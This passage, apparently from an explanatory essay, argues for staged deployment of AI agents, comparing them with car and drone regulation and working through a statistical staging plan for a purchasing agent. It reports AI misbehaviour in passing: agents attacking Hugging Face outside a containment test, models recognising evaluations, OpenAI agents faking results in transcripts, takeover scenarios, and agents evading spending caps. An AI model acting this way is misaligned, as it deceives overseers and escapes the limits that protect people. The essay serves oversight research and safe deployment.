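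His proposal has four parts. The developer first makes sure that the system follows instructions in safe situations, and then that it is not only pretending to. Next, the developer studies how behavior carries over from one kind of safe situation to another, until it can predict how the system will behave in dangerous ones. Finally, the instructions have to rule out seizing control. The experiments on evaluation awareness show that the second part is already hard, since AISI could not tell whether Opus 5.5 was better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

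Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, described how this could go wrong in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). In her scenario, a company trains a model in a laboratory until human evaluators find its behavior acceptable. The company then deploys many copies to automate scientific research, and the copies try to take over. She considered the exact story very unlikely but thought a more realistic version would usually end the same way, unless one of her main assumptions was wrong.

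Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods have to work on a system strong enough to do so. They say the first attempt has to succeed because nobody could correct a mistake after that point. They expect a far more capable system to have options that weaker ones lacked, and to differ in ways that earlier tests could not reveal. Ariane 5 had a similar problem on a much smaller scale, when software that had worked on Ariane 4 was exposed to conditions that the older rocket could never produce.

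### Gradual or sudden danger

Advocates of iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each, draw a different conclusion. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with so much caution because it then expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap. It now expects a continuous series of systems and believes the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing systems gradually also gives society time to adapt.

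The two sides disagree about whether danger will rise gradually or suddenly. If it rises gradually, each system's failures will resemble those of the next, and the early ones will be small enough to survive. Each stage then extends only a little beyond the evidence, as in Bishop and colleagues' model. If danger rises suddenly, the first failure of a new kind may be too large to learn from. A contributor to the discussion around *Sharp left turn discourse* defends the gradual view, arguing that developers gain experience with every generation of models, but concedes that AI systems improving themselves could invalidate this argument.

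Even if AI agents' abilities improve smoothly, a software enclosure may fail suddenly, just as a lock can stop every burglar until a slightly more skilled one comes along. The behavior of successive models has not changed smoothly either. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across three OpenAI models. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% to 60% and then fell to 1% or less. These changes show that a small step between models can produce a large change in behavior. They are not evidence of a final, irreversible jump, since people survived and learned from all of them.

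The attack on Hugging Face fits parts of both arguments. It happened early enough for outside investigators to study it and publish their findings, as advocates of iterative deployment would hope. But the agents caused harm outside a test that was supposed to contain them, and OpenAI had not stopped the behavior when it first appeared in training. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

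Anthropic releases its models in stages but does not claim this is enough. After reviewing its own models' unauthorized actions, Anthropic wrote that it was still hard to identify the most worrying behavior before release. The company wants alignment and security to improve faster than AI's abilities, and supports coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of development.

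## What a staging path for AI agents would require

At each gate in a staging path, someone has to decide in advance what evidence is enough to move to the next stage. Regulators have done this for driverless cars and drones. The guidance for AI agents is newer and lets each company decide how much evidence is enough.

### Gates for cars and drones

Before a car uses public roads, the California DMV requires the company to test it in an enclosed setting, under controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, every operational design domain planned for it. The company then decides for itself whether the car is safe enough to continue. An ordinary driverless car must then complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. The company must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's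 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The rules set a minimum number of miles but no maximum number of failures. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules don't define this term.

The California DMV requires a company that already has a deployment permit to get new approval for any of seven changes, such as driving in a new area, using a new type of road or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The DMV then asks for an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. Software updates are not among the seven changes, so an update like the one that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses would not by itself require new approval.

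California requires truck makers to drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage, but up to 400,000 of those miles may be in other states with the same or comparable conditions. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes comparable conditions as having similar road types, speeds, lane use, climate and signs. The list does not mention traffic, although many of the situations a truck encounters come from other drivers' behavior.

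UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, deals with the quality of the safety case. Koopman was its main author. A company breaks its case into claims, such as "the car stops for wheelchair users", and supports each one with an argument and evidence. The standard lists many hazards, and the company must address each one or explain why it can be left out. The company must also choose measurements that would show if a claim turned out to be false, and have an independent assessor check the case. UL 4600 does not set a required mileage or an acceptable crash rate, so two companies could meet it with very different levels of risk.

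European drone rules tie the amount of evidence they require to where the drone will fly. The simplest flights need no prior approval, and the riskiest need certification similar to that for crewed aircraft. For flights in between, the operator usually assesses the risk using the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). The risk to people on the ground depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. This risk is lowest over a controlled area closed to the public. Elsewhere, in the current version of SORA, each tenfold increase in population density raises the risk class by about one step.

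The operator combines this with the risk of hitting other aircraft. The result determines which safety measures the flight needs and how strong the proof for each must be. Some measures need only the operator's own declaration, while others need test results or checks by an outside body. SORA also requires stronger containment if a runaway drone could reach a crowd outside the planned flight area.

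That last requirement would suit AI agents well. PocketOS lost its live database because an agent in a test environment could reach a key to it. But nobody has a map of the damage an agent could do from a given computer, comparable to the population density maps that aviation authorities can consult.

### Guidance for agents

On January 22, 2026, Singapore launched a framework for deploying agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from its digital ministry, MDDI. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

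IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the agency expanded in May, recommends rolling out agents gradually, perhaps starting with trained users, a few approved tools or low-risk internal systems. It gives the example of GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. In October 2025, GovTech gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

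In the second phase, GovTech is extending the agents to developers in other agencies and later to contractors. Its own developers will try the new tool connections first, starting with a design program. This order keeps new users and new tools mostly apart, which should make problems easier to trace. IMDA's reported lessons from the first phase mostly concern convenience, such as network settings and too many approval requests. IMDA does not report how many tasks the agents completed or how many failures GovTech would have accepted.

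In another of IMDA's examples, the company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how easily a person could check the work. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes fixes that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back will not undo the exposure of messages the impostor has read.

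Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

- An operator directs the agent, which acts on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent asks.
- An approver decides only on risky steps or when the agent is stuck.
- An observer watches and can switch it off.

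"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask for permission. The paper also proposes certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have in a particular setting. To help set that level, testers could look for the least human involvement that still lets the agent meet an accuracy target.

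These levels describe who decides, but not how much harm a mistake would do or how carefully the person decides. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of requests count as approvers, but some may have done little more than observe.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), considers markets in which AI agents trade with each other. It classifies them by whether people designed them and by how easily money and goods cross into the human economy. In a market with a closed border, losses stay inside. Tomasev and colleagues expect a large market with open borders to emerge by default, and worry that a crash there could spread to the human economy. They want agent markets to be designed so that people can steer them.

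An operator could use a controllable border as a gate by letting more money cross as evidence built up, but the proposal does not specify how much evidence would justify opening the border further. Anthropic's parallel markets, in which no goods changed hands, had an almost closed border.

### A purchasing agent in four stages

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers do not come from any of these frameworks. A manufacturer places 200 orders a day and wants an agent to place them instead. It counts an order as harmful if the order costs the company more than $100 that it can't recover, breaks a law or contract, or reveals confidential information. The company wants no more than 1 harmful order in 10,000.

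| Stage | Permissions | New hazards | Evidence needed to move on | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated orders | Works on copies of past requests, with no access to suppliers or money | Misread requests; an agent that recognizes the simulation | 3,000 varied requests with no harmful order | Any attempt to reach a real supplier or account stops the trial |
| Drafts | Drafts real orders from known suppliers, and staff approve each one | Urgent or incomplete requests; staff who approve out of habit | 30,000 drafts with none harmful before staff corrections; staff catch most planted errors | A serious new kind of error, or staff who miss too many planted errors |
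| Known suppliers | Orders without approval, up to $500 each and $20,000 a day | Bad orders that nobody stops; large orders split to fit the cap; hacked supplier accounts | 10,000 orders checked through to delivery, none harmful; 300 different attacks by outside testers, none successful | Any attempt to evade a cap, or four harmful orders in 10,000 |
| Open market | Buys from new sellers under the same caps, with staff approving each seller's first order | Fake shops, hidden instructions and manipulative sellers | Any higher cap or further loss of approval needs its own gate | One successful attack, or losses above a limit set in advance |

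The second and third stages use the same suppliers and requests, so the record of drafts applies well to the third stage. The main change is that nobody checks an order before it goes out. On the open market, the agent will meet new sellers, and the drafts provide little evidence of how it will deal with them.

If finance staff compare orders with deliveries once a week, a faulty agent can spend at most $100,000 in five working days before anyone looks. The payment system should enforce the caps, because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. IMDA warns that such limits can be bypassed or "forgotten". The caps do not limit every kind of harm. A wrong $40 valve could stop a production line, and an agent could send a confidential design to a seller without spending anything.

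Four harmful orders in 10,000 is a reasonable trigger for returning an agent to an earlier stage, because an agent whose rate of harmful orders is exactly at the company's limit would reach that number less than 2% of the time. A single serious error may justify going back sooner. The company could also move the agent back for only one category of goods, much as California banned Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

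### How many orders are enough

If none of 30,000 orders is harmful, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the rate of harmful orders is no higher than 1 in 10,000. At 200 orders a day, the trial takes 150 working days.

Even a good agent may fail this test. An agent that places one harmful order in every 50,000 on average, a fifth of the allowed rate, has about a 45% chance of placing at least one in 30,000. The company should therefore decide beforehand whether a single failure sends the agent back or only lengthens the trial.

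The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harmful order. If staff notice only a fraction d of them, the number of apparently clean orders needed is

3 / (d × 0.0001)

| Result of the trial | Orders needed | Working days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful orders, and staff would notice all of them | 30,000 | 150 |
| One harmful order, and staff would notice all of them | 47,400 | 237 |
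| None noticed, and staff would notice 80% | 37,500 | 188 |
| None noticed, and staff would notice 13.6% | 220,600 | 1,103 |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The testers were reviewing code, not purchases, but the figure shows how much an inattentive reviewer can weaken the evidence from a clean record. The company can estimate the figure for its own staff by planting harmful drafts among the real ones and blocking them before they reach a supplier. IMDA similarly suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond.

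The orders also have to be representative. Thirty thousand orders for printer paper would not show how the agent buys industrial chemicals.

### When the model changes

A model update resets the count to zero unless the company has good reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If the developer updates the model every month, the company can collect only about 4,000 orders on each version. After a clean month, it could conclude only that the rate is no higher than 7.5 in 10,000, so it would never reach its target with one version's record alone.

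One solution is to keep using the old version for as long as the developer offers it. Another is to run the new version on the 30,000 requests from the draft stage, whose outcomes the company already knows. If the new version places the same order in 99% of cases, staff need to examine only the 300 orders that differ, which might take a few days instead of 150 days. If none of those is harmful, the new version has also passed 30,000 requests.

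This replay is weaker evidence than real use. The new version might write to suppliers differently and get different replies, and it may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. The company could reduce this uncertainty by again having staff approve the first few thousand real orders.

California makes a similar compromise by requiring 25,000 miles, half the original mileage, after certain changes. IMDA lists model updates among the events that should trigger a review and suggests that they may need a full review, but it does not specify how much of the earlier record a company may keep.

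### What to change, test and record

The manufacturer should relax one limit at a time. If it admitted new sellers and raised the spending cap on the same day, and losses then rose, it would not know which change to reverse.

Hazards that are rare in one stage but common in the next need their own tests before the agent moves to the next stage. Suppose 1 in 100,000 orders from known suppliers involves someone trying to deceive the agent, for example through a hacked account. The company would have only about a 26% chance of seeing even one attempt in 30,000 orders. If deception rises to 1 in 100 orders on the open market, an agent that falls for 10% of attempts would place 10 harmful orders per 10,000, ten times the company's limit.

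This is why the third stage includes 300 attacks by outside testers. If the agent resists all 300, it probably falls for no more than about 1% of similar attacks, which keeps harm from attacks to about 1 order in 10,000. The attacks have to be varied, and the testers need to keep inventing new ones because real attackers will.

The company should record which protections prevented a loss. If a bank blocks an agent's payment to a fake shop, the company loses nothing, but the agent has still failed.

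The California DMV used to require a report whenever a test driver switched off the automated system. Companies objected that many of these takeovers were routine, and the DMV now asks only about those that follow a malfunction. The new count is easier to interpret, but it relies on the company to classify each takeover, and a cautious driver may step in before a fault becomes visible. The manufacturer could avoid this problem by keeping a full log and sorting it later. IMDA recommends logs that nobody can delete failures from, which is a sensible precaution after OpenAI's agents faked results in their own transcripts.

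Finally, the company should count the agent's exposure to hard cases instead of its time in service. A gate might require 200 urgent requests, 100 discontinued products and 50 disputed invoices, however long these take to arrive. A consultancy in one of IMDA's case studies took a similar approach when it tested whether a property company's agents would leak data. It used seven user accounts across different areas of the business, and asked increasingly indirect questions about information each user was not allowed to see. Months of ordinary use might never have included some of these combinations of user and question.

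### Objections to staging agents

Staging costs money and delays benefits. Heavy trucks show how long the delay can be. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that driverless trucking advanced in Texas while California effectively barred it. Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test such trucks only in August 2026 (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). A few days earlier, the Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, had sued the state over the new rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

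For the purchasing agent, checking all 30,000 drafts may not be worth the cost. If staff take two minutes to approve each order and cost $40 an hour, approvals cost about $267 a day. If 1 in 1,000 of the agent's orders were harmful and each lost the full $500, the losses would be about $100 a day. The company needs 3,000 clean drafts, or 15 working days, to show that the rate of harmful orders is no higher than that. It could then let the agent buy office supplies without approval after three weeks, while staff keep approving chemicals and machine parts, where a mistake could cost far more than the price of the order.

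A company that follows every stage may lose business to a competitor that skips some. Voluntary guidance does little to prevent this, and a company can move to a place with looser rules. But skipping a stage is not always reckless. Aurora's trucks, for example, reached the highway without an oilfield stage. Outsiders who control access can make the checks between the remaining stages harder to avoid, as California does with permits. Retailers, banks and insurers could do the same for purchasing agents by requiring evidence before they accept an agent's orders, process its payments or cover its losses. They have a reason to do so if they bear some of the losses, though a retailer that wants more sales may be tempted to accept weak evidence.

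A developer that releases a general-purpose model to the public releases it into every setting at once. On the same day, one customer may use it to fix code and another may connect it to a bank account. The developer can't send each customer through a staging path, but each customer can stage the permissions it gives the agent. This works reasonably well for spending money or deleting files, but less well for a model that can break into other computers, because the model has that ability whatever its permissions. For such models, the developer needs its own gate before release, and the customer needs containment that matches what the agent could reach if it got out.

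Many copies of the same model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same purchasing agent, each with a $20,000 daily cap. Each company has limited its own losses, but a shared fault could cause the agents to misspend $20 million in a day. The companies also cannot shorten the trial by pooling their orders. Together they would place 30,000 orders in little more than an hour of an eight-hour day, but that hour would probably not include a holiday shortage or a scam that first appears the next month.

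The developer can reduce this risk by sending an update to ten of the companies first. Together they would place 2,000 orders a day, so a day with no harmful orders would rule out harmful order rates above about 1 in 670, with at most $200,000 at stake. This trial would miss rarer faults, as well as any scam that appears only after the update has reached everyone. The developer would therefore need a way to stop all the copies quickly, and the companies would need to report failures to the developer even when their own losses were small.
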